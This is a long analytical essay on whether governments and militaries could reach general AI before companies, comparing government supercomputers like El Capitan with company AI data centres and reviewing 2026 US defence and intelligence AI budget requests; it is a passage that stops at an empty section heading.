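# Whether military computing power and simulations give governments an advantage in reaching advanced AI

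## The claim, and three ways a government could be first

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Private companies do most of the work towards it, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such an effort itself, describes very little government oversight of that work. Some people nevertheless expect a state to get there before any company, usually through its armed forces. Militaries and weapons laboratories own large supercomputers, run elaborate simulations of war, can pay for scientists, and can keep secrets.

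Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments own, or can obtain, more computing power than companies.
2. Military simulations (software that represents forces, weapons and terrain so that people or programs can practise operations) give AI systems a training ground that companies lack.
3. Governments can assemble the scientists and engineers that the work needs.
4. Secrecy lets a government use everyone else's research while it hides its own.
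5. So a military is likely to reach general AI before anyone else.

This list is a reconstruction, because people tend to make the argument in pieces and no well-known text seems to contain all of it. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*, a paper from about 2018, probably comes nearest. He writes that a nuclear superpower has almost unlimited money for a secret project, large computing resources, pools of data and many experienced researchers, and that a secret agency could read the open literature without publishing anything in return. He mostly discusses simulations as a way to predict what people will do, and mentions in passing that the US National Security Agency (NSA) works on such things. He also suggests that a program for winning strategic games might need a simulated world to plan in, which is close to premise 2. But he doubts that anyone could make a perfect model of the world without general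 AI. If he is right, and a decent simulation is not enough to train on, premise 2 is circular, because building the simulation would require the general AI it is meant to help create.

Turchin also reaches a different conclusion, so citing him for step 5 misrepresents his argument. He writes about narrow AI, meaning systems that excel at limited tasks such as codebreaking or planning. In his scenario, an intelligence agency uses its lead in narrow AI to stop everyone else from building general AI.

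Step 5 does appear, without the premises, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), which gives a "decent chance" that governments will be the first to build general AI. It argues that the militaries of powerful countries, unless they are very naive, are unlikely to leave such research in private hands. This reason does not depend on supercomputers or simulations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar forecast in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, where a government project starts once scientists, executives and officials agree that general AI is close. A state could lag on all four premises and still be first this way, so refuting the premises would not refute either forecast.

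### The AGI-09 survey

Expert opinion offers limited help. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general AI held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

The researchers asked them how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be with each of three possible builders of the first general AI able to pass the Turing test (to converse well enough to pass for a human): an open-source project, the United States military, and a for-profit private company. The answers varied widely. Four people put the likelihood above 60% for every builder. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so most respondents thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

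The survey did not ask respondents which of the three was most likely to be first. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the topics the questionnaire covered, from timing to the software the first systems would run on, and this question is not among them. The survey therefore records what 21 people feared if the military succeeded, but not how likely they thought it was to succeed. AI Impacts also warns that people who attend conferences like this one are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will come.

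*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) asked respondents to imagine an extra $100 billion a year of funding (mistyped as $1 billion on some questionnaires), and their predicted dates moved by only a few years. Many thought that progress would come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several preferred modest grants to many groups over a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the atomic bomb. The paper concludes that respondents were sceptical of massive research funding, especially if it was concentrated on few approaches. If correct, this weakens the argument for a government advantage, because extra money would help a government little. But money has since turned out to matter a great deal, as the strongest systems have come from developers who spent more and more on computing.

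### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them. Developers produce the weights through a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months in which the program processes an enormous amount of text or other data and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the program's output. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model, even if someone else trained it.

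Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running AI systems. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is a number of FLOP, while the speed of a machine is a number of FLOP *per second*, and mixing up the two ruins any comparison between a government's supercomputer and a company's data centre. For the kind of network behind chatbots, a common rule of thumb is:

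training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments in the training data

By this rule, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word fragments takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need six million seconds, or about 70 days, running constantly at full speed. Real training runs often reach half of the rated speed or less, so five months is a safer guess. Judging premise 1 therefore requires knowing both how fast a government's machines are and how long it could spare them from their present work.

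Premise 2 depends on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: a system acts, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that Turchin mentions, learned chess this way by playing against itself. The system needs an environment to act in. For chess, the rules are enough, since they describe the game completely and a computer can play millions of games quickly. The hope behind premise 2 is that a simulated war could provide an environment for learning skills that matter outside a board game.

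"General AI" is the least clearly defined of these terms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* uses AGI for AI that is competitive with humans in every cognitive domain. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell whether general AI has come within reach of a Manhattan Project, describes it more loosely as AI that outperforms humans in "many or all tasks". The AGI-09 question required only passing a Turing test, and when respondents asked which kind, the researchers steered them towards an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one. That is a far lower bar than competing with humans in every cognitive domain, so a developer could pass the test years before meeting the stricter definition, and a different developer might be first to meet each.

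The term "Super Intelligence" in American official documents can now mislead readers, because it covers ordinary AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The full text, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* describes that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which would seem to include an email spam filter. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact.

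The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office is now the Super Intelligence Office, but the new name is not evidence that the Pentagon has superintelligence. The opening of the order praises current systems highly but reports no test result and names no new system. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) points out that the change of name marks no technological milestone, and that researchers normally keep "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical systems beyond human-level general intelligence. When the name changed, the head of the office announced that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted.

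### Building, control and access

Step 5 has a military "reaching" general AI first, and that could mean any of the following.

- **First by building.** A government makes the system itself. It pays for the training run, decides what goes into it and holds the weights.
- **First by control.** A government commands the company that makes the system. Officials can order the company to train a model, hand it over, hold it back or stop, and the company has to obey.
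- **First by access.** A government uses the system before others do. Here one has to say who the others are, because being ahead of the public, ahead of a rival state and ahead of the developer are very different achievements.

Writers on the subject do not always keep these three ways separate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay reaches a conclusion about building, but the reason it gives, that militaries would not leave the research in private hands, is about control. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* describes possible geopolitical dominance for the first nation state "with access to AGI", which, read literally, could describe a customer. In the scenario in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, the US government takes over so completely that it becomes the builder, with all development of general AI in a single project under its direct control.

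*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, disagrees with him. It suggests that general AI may be "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of producers combine with their own tools and data. In that case, the essay argues, a government can keep its military secrets without controlling the whole industry that supplies the input, as already happens with most military technologies. If that is right, a military may need only access to general AI.

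The four premises are almost entirely about whether a government can build advanced AI itself. Whether it can control a developer depends on its legal powers and its willingness to use them, and early access depends mostly on what it can negotiate or compel. A state with no supercomputer of its own could have both control and early access. A military's use of a company's frontier model is therefore not evidence for the premises, and a government could get general AI before its rivals even if none of the premises held for it.

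### Three hard cases

Suppose first that a company builds the system under a military contract. The government can still count as the builder, as it does for the atomic bomb, even though the Manhattan Project relied on contractors (DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford). It depends on what the government buys. If the state pays for the training run, sets its aims and keeps the weights, it is first by building. If it buys the use of a model that the company trained for the general market, that counts as access.

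Some cases will fall in between, where a company trains its existing model further on military data. These look closer to access, because the company had already supplied most of the compute and nearly all of the know-how. Knowing which organisation a programme officially belongs to doesn't help much in classifying it either. Vincent describes the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence, as software built by Palantir and overseen by a Pentagon office.

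Suppose an agency receives a model 30 days before the public does. This is close to real policy. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump asked for a month of access to advanced models before their release in an executive order of June 2026, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Such an agency is first by access relative to the public and to any rival state that has not stolen the model. It is still behind the developer, whose staff have been using the model since training ended or earlier, and it has no control unless it can also forbid the release. The value of the month depends on how the agency uses it. Testers looking for dangerous abilities gain a warning, while an intelligence service that uses the model immediately gains a head start, much of which it loses on the day of release.

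In the last case, a company's model runs on a classified network, which carries secret material and is cut off from the public internet. The refusals that the developer trained into the model and the filters around it have been removed. The government then has something no ordinary customer can buy, and it may keep it for years. This is still access, though exclusive access is worth more than a 30-day lead. The government controls this copy of the model but not the company, so it has to ask again if it wants the next model.

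Removing the limits also does not put the government ahead of the developer, which can run the same weights without the filters and may already have a better model in-house. But an observer who saw only what the classified system could do, and compared it with the public version, might well conclude that the government had made a secret breakthrough of its own.

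## The computing power that governments own

Premise 1 looks strong judging by the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, which is published twice a year. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), public bodies own seven of the ten fastest machines in the June edition. Three of the seven belong to the US Department of Energy, and each of these is an exascale machine, meaning it performs more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. Eni, an Italian oil company, owns two of the other three machines, and Microsoft owns the third, which ranks seventh. The top ten did not change in the November edition (TOP500, 2026).

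But the ranking is a poor guide to who could train a frontier model. It measures how fast computers do a kind of arithmetic that AI training hardly uses, and it doesn't include many of the largest AI machines.

### What the ranking measures

A computer that stores a number in 64 bits can keep about sixteen decimal digits, but with 16 bits it can keep only two or three. Physics simulations usually need 64 bits. A simulated explosion advances in many tiny steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so rounding errors can accumulate until the result is useless. Training a neural network tolerates much larger rounding errors, because each adjustment to the weights is already a rough estimate from a small sample of the data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares using fewer bits to writing "$15 billion" for a sum known to the cent. Developers mostly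 used 32 bits for training until the 2010s, moved to 16 late in that decade, and now seem to be moving to 8.

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process many more of them per second. El Capitan, the fastest American government machine, uses a chip that AMD rates at 61.3 trillion operations per second for ordinary 64-bit work and 122.6 trillion for multiplying 64-bit matrices (grids of numbers). At 16 bits the rating is 980.6 trillion, eight to sixteen times the 64-bit ratings.

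TOP500 ranks machines by LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. A companion mixed-precision test lets the computer do most of that job at lower precision and then correct the answer. The order changes a good deal on this test, with LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place on the main list, falling to fourth and El Capitan taking the lead. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from recent Nvidia AI chips, is 21st on the main list with about a thirteenth of El Capitan's score, but seventh on the mixed-precision test with a fifth of El Capitan's score. Pilz and colleagues note that Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku are fairly close on LINPACK, yet Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits because Fugaku has no chips designed for low-precision work.

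Even the mixed-precision test does not measure how well a machine can train an AI model. Training spreads one computation over thousands of accelerators (chips that do many simple calculations at once), which must constantly exchange results. A slow network therefore leaves expensive chips idle, and too little memory per chip forces the developer to split the model into more pieces. Training performance depends on the number of accelerators, their memory and the network, and no single score measures all three.

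Participation in the TOP500 is also voluntary. Pilz and colleagues point out that a cloud company has little to gain from it, since the test occupies machines and engineers that could be earning money and reveals the machine's size to competitors. The most notable machine missing from the list is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis. In March 2025 it was the largest known AI supercomputer, with 200,000 Nvidia chips. Eagle reached seventh place with about 14,400 chips of the same family, so Colossus would probably have come first by a wide margin, even at 64-bit precision.

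### The American machines and their work

The US government's three exascale machines compare as follows. Speeds come from the June 2026 TOP500 list and are in units of 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Machine | Laboratory | 64-bit score | Mixed-precision score | Power during the 64-bit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | 1.81 | 16.7 | 29.7 MW |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1.35 | 11.4 | 24.6 MW |
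| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | 1.01 | 11.6 | 38.7 MW |

None of them belongs to the armed forces. El Capitan comes closest to military use. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. The United States no longer tests warheads by exploding them, so the NNSA relies on experiments and simulation to judge whether they would still work, a programme it calls stockpile stewardship. Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) calls supercomputing an essential part of that programme.

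Before the machine arrived, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) planned to use it for "ensembles" of detailed three-dimensional simulations, in which scientists run a simulation many times with slightly different inputs to learn how much the result might vary. Now that the machine is running, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes much the same work: high-resolution models of weapons, and estimates of the uncertainty in how they would perform. The laboratory's *Strategic Deterrence* (2025) also mentions large machine-learning tools that work alongside the simulations. But those tools serve weapons science, and nothing in these accounts suggests an attempt to build a general-purpose frontier model.

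Livermore also shares El Capitan, because its computing centre serves Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the NNSA. In December 2024, officials expected to move the machine onto the classified network in mid-March 2025 (Salem, *Wrap up*, 2024). Open research goes to a smaller sibling, Tuolumne, which Tom's Hardware expected to have 10% to 15% of El Capitan's speed (*Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*). Livermore has since added another cluster, but it is also for stockpile stewardship and other national security work (Nextgov, *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*, 2026).

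Frontier (2022) and Aurora (2023) belong to the department's Office of Science. Researchers from universities, companies and government laboratories compete for time on them to study subjects such as materials, climate and fusion.

The Pentagon's High Performance Computing Modernization Program dates from the early 1990s and runs computing centres for the Army, Navy and Air Force. Engineers use them to study the airflow over an aircraft or the strength of a hull, and forecasters use them for weather and ocean conditions. None of the programme's machines is in the TOP500's top ten, so any it has entered have less than a quarter of El Capitan's speed. People who cite "the military's supercomputers" are therefore mostly talking about computers that the military does not own. To train a large model on existing government computers, the Pentagon would have to borrow the Department of Energy's.

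### A hundred days of El Capitan

How large a model could El Capitan train if someone cleared its schedule? The formula is:

training FLOP = accelerators × speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, counts 44,544 accelerators. Each has a rated 16-bit speed of about 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the machine achieves 35% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the result is:

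44,544 × 9.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

By the rule of thumb for training given earlier, that would be enough to train a model with a trillion weights on about 22 trillion word fragments. The machine should also have enough memory. Each accelerator has 128 gigabytes according to AMD's data sheet, for a total of about 5.7 million gigabytes, while a trillion-weight model needs about 16,000 gigabytes for its weights and the running records that training algorithms commonly keep. The network is probably adequate too, since Livermore wanted one for large simulations in which many nodes work together.

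The result depends heavily on numerical precision. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan* gives the machine's peak speed as 2.79 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is the 64-bit figure. Using that speed in the formula gives about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixteenth of the better estimate. The usual headline figures therefore understate what El Capitan could do for AI, even though the ranking makes it look stronger than it is in comparison with companies.

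The 35% is the least certain input. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% when they estimate what company training runs required, and El Capitan's mixed-precision score is about 38% of its rated 16-bit speed. That score is only weak support for the 35%, because solving equations for a few hours is much easier to sustain than a training run of several months, during which parts and software fail. Pilz and colleagues also cite an assessment by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than Nvidia's H100 despite a higher rated speed. El Capitan's chip is closely related to the MI300X. If its operators achieved only 20%, the total would drop to about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training in 8 bits could at best roughly double the total.

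The research institute Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest estimate it had published as of September 2025. El Capitan would need just over a year to match that. Even if El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora could train one model together for 100 days at their mixed-precision test speeds, they would reach only about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No comparable estimate seems to be public for the closed models of 2026, which probably took more than Grok 4.

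Using El Capitan for 100 days would take more than a quarter of its yearly output, and three weapons laboratories have plans for that time. A president who thought the matter urgent could presumably order them to wait, so the obstacle is one of priorities. But the final training run is only part of the computing needed, because developers first run many smaller experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. A team that had only El Capitan would have to do all of this work on the same machine, and it would need much longer than the formula's estimate.

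### How companies overtook governments

Premise 1 is wrong now, but it was right in about 2018, when Turchin wrote of the large computing resources of a nuclear superpower. Governments owned the leading machines then. Pilz and colleagues trace how ownership has changed since.

They defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus, with chips suited to AI, that had at least 1% of the leading system's speed when the new system started running. To find them, they searched Google in consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and used a language model to extract machine names from more than 20,000 web pages. They added entries from the TOP500, company announcements and existing compilations, and checked the candidates by hand. This produced a dataset of about 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. To calculate the ownership shares, they dropped duplicates, planned machines and doubtful cases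 and added some older machines, which left 470.

Summit, a Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge, was the leader in 16-bit speed in June 2019. Its successor Frontier led in June 2022 and June 2023. A Meta cluster was ahead by June 2024, and Colossus led by March 2025, with more than 50 times Summit's speed. The speed of the best company machines had grown 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the best public ones. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the speed of Colossus. The difference in spending was even larger. Pilz and colleagues estimate that El Capitan and Frontier cost about $600 million each and that the hardware of Colossus cost $7 billion.

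Companies also built far more machines. Their share of the total speed in the dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines with both public and private owners make up the rest. The public share includes universities as well as governments, across all countries, so any one government owns only part of that 15%.

The study's weakness is its coverage. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset holds only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the gaps are uneven, with 43% of Meta's chips included and none of Apple's. Adding one very large machine could noticeably change the shares. They still consider the shift to companies robust because it is so large and appears throughout the dataset. That seems right, since overlooking a few machines would be unlikely to produce a fall from 60% to 15% unless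 nearly all of them belonged to governments.

A newer count, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), uses chip vendors' accounts, analysts' figures and news reports to estimate who bought the world's leading AI chips. Because chips differ, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is lower than the 80% in Pilz and colleagues only because it leaves out all other companies.

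According to Epoch AI, much of the other 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, AI developers and Chinese buyers rather than to governments. Its "China" category covers companies based there, not the Chinese government, and it groups the US national laboratories with private firms under "Other". Companies also own most of the computing power in "sovereign AI", Nvidia's name for projects that governments outside the United States support. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

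Nobody has published a figure for the AI computing power of governments alone, but by a rough calculation, the three best-known government supercomputers in the United States have about half of one per cent of the world's total. El Capitan's chip has almost exactly the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the whole machine is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. Judging by the mixed-precision scores, Frontier and Aurora bring the three machines to a little over 100,000. Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered the equivalent of about 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025.

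### The largest company sites

When Livermore unveiled El Capitan in November 2024 as the world's most powerful supercomputer, Colossus already had more than twice its capacity for AI. The gap has since widened. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single site had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, 370,000 that October, and 760,000 in May 2026. The May 2026 site, Meta's Prometheus, had the capacity of about seventeen El Capitans. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to pass a million during the summer. The record had been doubling about every seven months, but that estimate rests on only ten data points, so the true pace could be much slower or faster.

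Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the electricity their computers can draw. In November 2026 the largest was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. El Capitan's peak is 34.8 megawatts, about a thirtieth of New Carlisle's capacity. Epoch AI's figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and it thinks about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the New Carlisle estimate were too high by that factor, the site's capacity would still be more than twenty times El Capitan's peak.

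A company may divide one of these sites among several jobs or customers rather than use it all to train one model, and much of the capacity goes to answering users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that it split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. Half of that capacity still equals about twenty El Capitans. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the estimate, had access to about 615,000 H100-equivalents, or about fourteen El Capitans.

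OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this from cloud companies, so a developer can reach the frontier without owning the hardware. A government could in principle rent or commission machines as well. The machines it already has are therefore evidence only about the "own" part of premise 1, not the "can obtain" part.

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who went on to work for Microsoft, suggests in informal notes on government and AI why governments fell behind. "50 MW sounds big to the government, but it's not for industry," he writes. He adds that politics helps decide where a government builds, while a company can go where there is land, power and cooling. Companies are also in more of a hurry. If Frontier is late, some scientists wait another six to twelve months for a result, whereas fortunes in the AI industry depend on leads of a few months. He concludes that the government has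 missed its chance of a large role in AI leadership and should concentrate on work with special needs, such as 64-bit science. His employer gives him an interest in that conclusion, but his point about scale agrees with the figures.

### Classified machines

The machines described above are only those that somebody has reported or noticed, and governments may own others. An intelligence agency has no reason to enter its best computer in a public ranking, and the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, which draws on public reports, would omit a machine that nobody had written about.

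Pilz and colleagues argue that the dataset probably covers public machines better than private ones, because governments tend to be much more open about their computers than companies are. If so, the true shift towards companies may be even larger than it appears. This is convincing for universities and civilian laboratories, but less so for secret agencies, which have stronger reasons to keep quiet than any company does. El Capitan offers some support for their argument, since its chips, speed and power consumption are public even though its work is secret. But one well-publicised weapons computer doesn't show that codebreaking agencies are as open about their machines.

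Counting chips from sellers' records is a better answer because it does not depend on owners announcing what they have. If five companies own 71% of the leading AI chips, all the world's governments together own at most 29%, including any secret machines. Premise 1 would then be false if it means that governments own more than companies. The count would miss chips that an agency designed and ordered for itself, because they would not appear in the sales of the companies that Epoch AI tracks.

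But a state needs only one very large machine to train a very large model, and the figures are less decisive about whether a single hidden machine exists. The remaining 29% comes to almost 6 million H100-equivalents. A secret project would have needed about 30% of that to match what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which is hard to believe given how many known buyers share it. A hidden machine the size of Colossus in early 2025 would have needed only about 1% of all the chips sold, which is well within the margin of error.

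Data centres are harder to overlook than chips. Epoch AI finds them through satellite imagery, news and announcements, and a large site would leave other traces, such as its demand for electricity. The sales figures alone cannot rule out a secret government cluster several times as large as El Capitan, but such a cluster would have been only about a quarter of the size of Prometheus in May 2026.

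## What governments are buying, and what a national project could buy

Governments today own too few machines to support premise 1, but a government with a trillion-dollar defence budget can buy more. In 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for enough money to make the Pentagon one of the larger owners of AI chips. By late November Congress had not provided the money.

### The AI Arsenal

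The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for a programme called the AI Arsenal for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the money would pay for hardened data centres at several sites, all secure enough for highly classified intelligence, and a first fleet of government-owned AI chips and supercomputers to go in them. Budget documents describe the plan as a move from "scattered clusters" of chips to one organised stock for the whole military.

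The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion for 200,000 chips. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy roughly 840,000 similar chips, equivalent to about nineteen El Capitans or slightly more than Meta had at Prometheus in May 2026. The money could buy more computing than this because newer chips do more work per dollar, or less because some of it would go to secure buildings, power and cooling. If all 840,000 chips ran for 100 days at 35% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the estimate for Grok 4. The Pentagon could therefore attempt a frontier model with these machines if it could link several sites closely enough for one training run. It would still be a few years behind the companies in building at this scale.

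Nothing in the published plans suggests that the Pentagon wants the machines to train large models. DefenseScoop connects the request with the Pentagon's rush to use commercial models in battle management, threat detection and supply, and running models for that many users takes many chips. One official said the infrastructure would support AI across the entire federal government. Still, most chips that can run a large model can also help to train one, so a later administration could change the purpose without buying new hardware.

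The administration sought the money through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. Of the $1.45 trillion requested for defence, $350 billion depended on a reconciliation bill. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Pentagon's comptroller as saying that the department chose this route for one-time increases and for more freedom over when to spend. Published figures for the AI part differ. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, perhaps because it includes related items.

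Senior Republicans doubted the plan early. In June 2026 Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defence spending, called another reconciliation bill with defence money "really not an option", MeriTalk reported. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted the same month that without the bill the department could not buy as much or move as fast. By mid-October the House had passed a budget resolution that allowed $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, and the Senate had stalled (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still calling $350 billion a minimum.

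The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a November defence bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into ordinary annual spending. Multiyear munitions contracts ($40.6 billion) and the Golden Dome missile defence system ($9.4 billion) appear to use up $50 billion of that. Even if the AI Arsenal received all of the remaining $19 billion, it would be about a third short, and drones and other programmes were competing for the same money.

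The bill was also only a committee proposal (The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026)). Three days after its release, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). He thought a smaller one might pass to cover the costs of the conflicts with Venezuela and Iran. So going into December 2026, Congress had neither funded the AI Arsenal nor formally rejected it. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December, mostly by continuing the previous year's spending.

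A government can raise far more money than any company, but officials have to persuade legislators who have other uses for it, which in 2026 included a war. Even approved money can move slowly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. Congress might well act faster if it believed that general AI was close. The record of 2026 is evidence of what the American government buys when its leaders call AI vital but do not treat it as an emergency.

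### Chips for the spy agencies

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy the chips that intelligence agencies needed for the latest AI models. Congress still had to approve the money, and the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity sooner. The article, reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), relies on unnamed current and former officials.

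The CIA, the NSA and other agencies on classified networks could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, a package that combines an ordinary processor with AI chips. Grace Blackwell needs a lot of electricity and liquid cooling, and the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings that could supply both. The White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company, partly because Mythos could also run on older chips.

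Even with immediate funding, the agencies would have waited a long time for more computing power. They mainly run their classified models on networks that Amazon operates, in data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones and follow stricter security rules. Amazon and the other providers cannot simply reassign a commercial building to secret work. The agencies could have used their unclassified networks instead, but they would have risked exposing secrets. Secrecy is an advantage in premise 4, but in this case it made computing slower and more expensive to get.

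The chip request was about 12% of the $78.1 billion that Congress gave in fiscal 2026 to the National Intelligence Program (ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*), the main civilian and national part of American intelligence spending. If the agencies had spent the full amount requested on hardware at Colossus's price per chip, they would have got about 260,000 chips, with roughly 15% of the computing power OpenAI had access to at the end of 2025.

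Details of the intelligence budget are secret, so it is hard to tell whether Congress has since approved the money. The White House's emergency request in June included $12.1 billion for classified programmes, according to Defense Daily's *White House’s Supplemental Request Seeks $67.1B For Iran War Costs*. That sum could include money for the chips, but this is a guess.

The shortage also makes the hidden machines discussed earlier seem less likely. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than developing one, yet the NSA and CIA struggled to find enough to run a commercial chatbot. That would be odd if an American agency secretly owned a cluster as large as the leading companies' sites. It isn't proof, though, because an agency might keep such a cluster for one programme and tell nobody else about it, and officials who want money have a reason to stress what they lack.

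### Data centres on Army land and the Genesis Mission

Some new AI computing on military bases will not belong to the military. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to find suitable sites on its bases and lease them competitively to data centre developers. The Army has since offered land at bases including Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. By law, the developer must pay at least the market value of the lease, in cash or in kind. The developer generally finances the building and can fill it with commercial customers, while the Army might take its payment as electricity, construction work or some of the computing capacity. The armed forces can use only the computing they negotiate or buy, so not every chip on a base counts as military computing power.

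The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is a more direct government effort. It is meant to combine the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. Under Memorandum 11, the June 2026 directive discussed below, the department must also use the mission to develop AI for national security, including through partnerships with companies.

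The largest machine planned for this work is Solstice, which the department announced in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory, with Nvidia and Oracle as partners. The plan calls for 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Solstice and 10,000 in a smaller companion, Equinox. Each Blackwell has a little over twice the 8-bit speed of an H100, so Solstice would equal about 230,000 H100s. For AI, it would be about five times as powerful as El Capitan but only about 30% as powerful as Prometheus was in May 2026. Its planned uses include training large AI models for open science, which is closer to building a frontier model than anything the Pentagon has described.

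Companies are helping to pay for these machines and will get to use them. At Oak Ridge the department is adding two more, Lux and Discovery, with the chip company AMD. Under the plan it announced, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would provide the site, and the two sides would share the computing time. The government gets large machines sooner this way, but only part of their computing time, and researchers in many fields will compete for that part, as they do on Frontier and Aurora.

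### Memorandum 11

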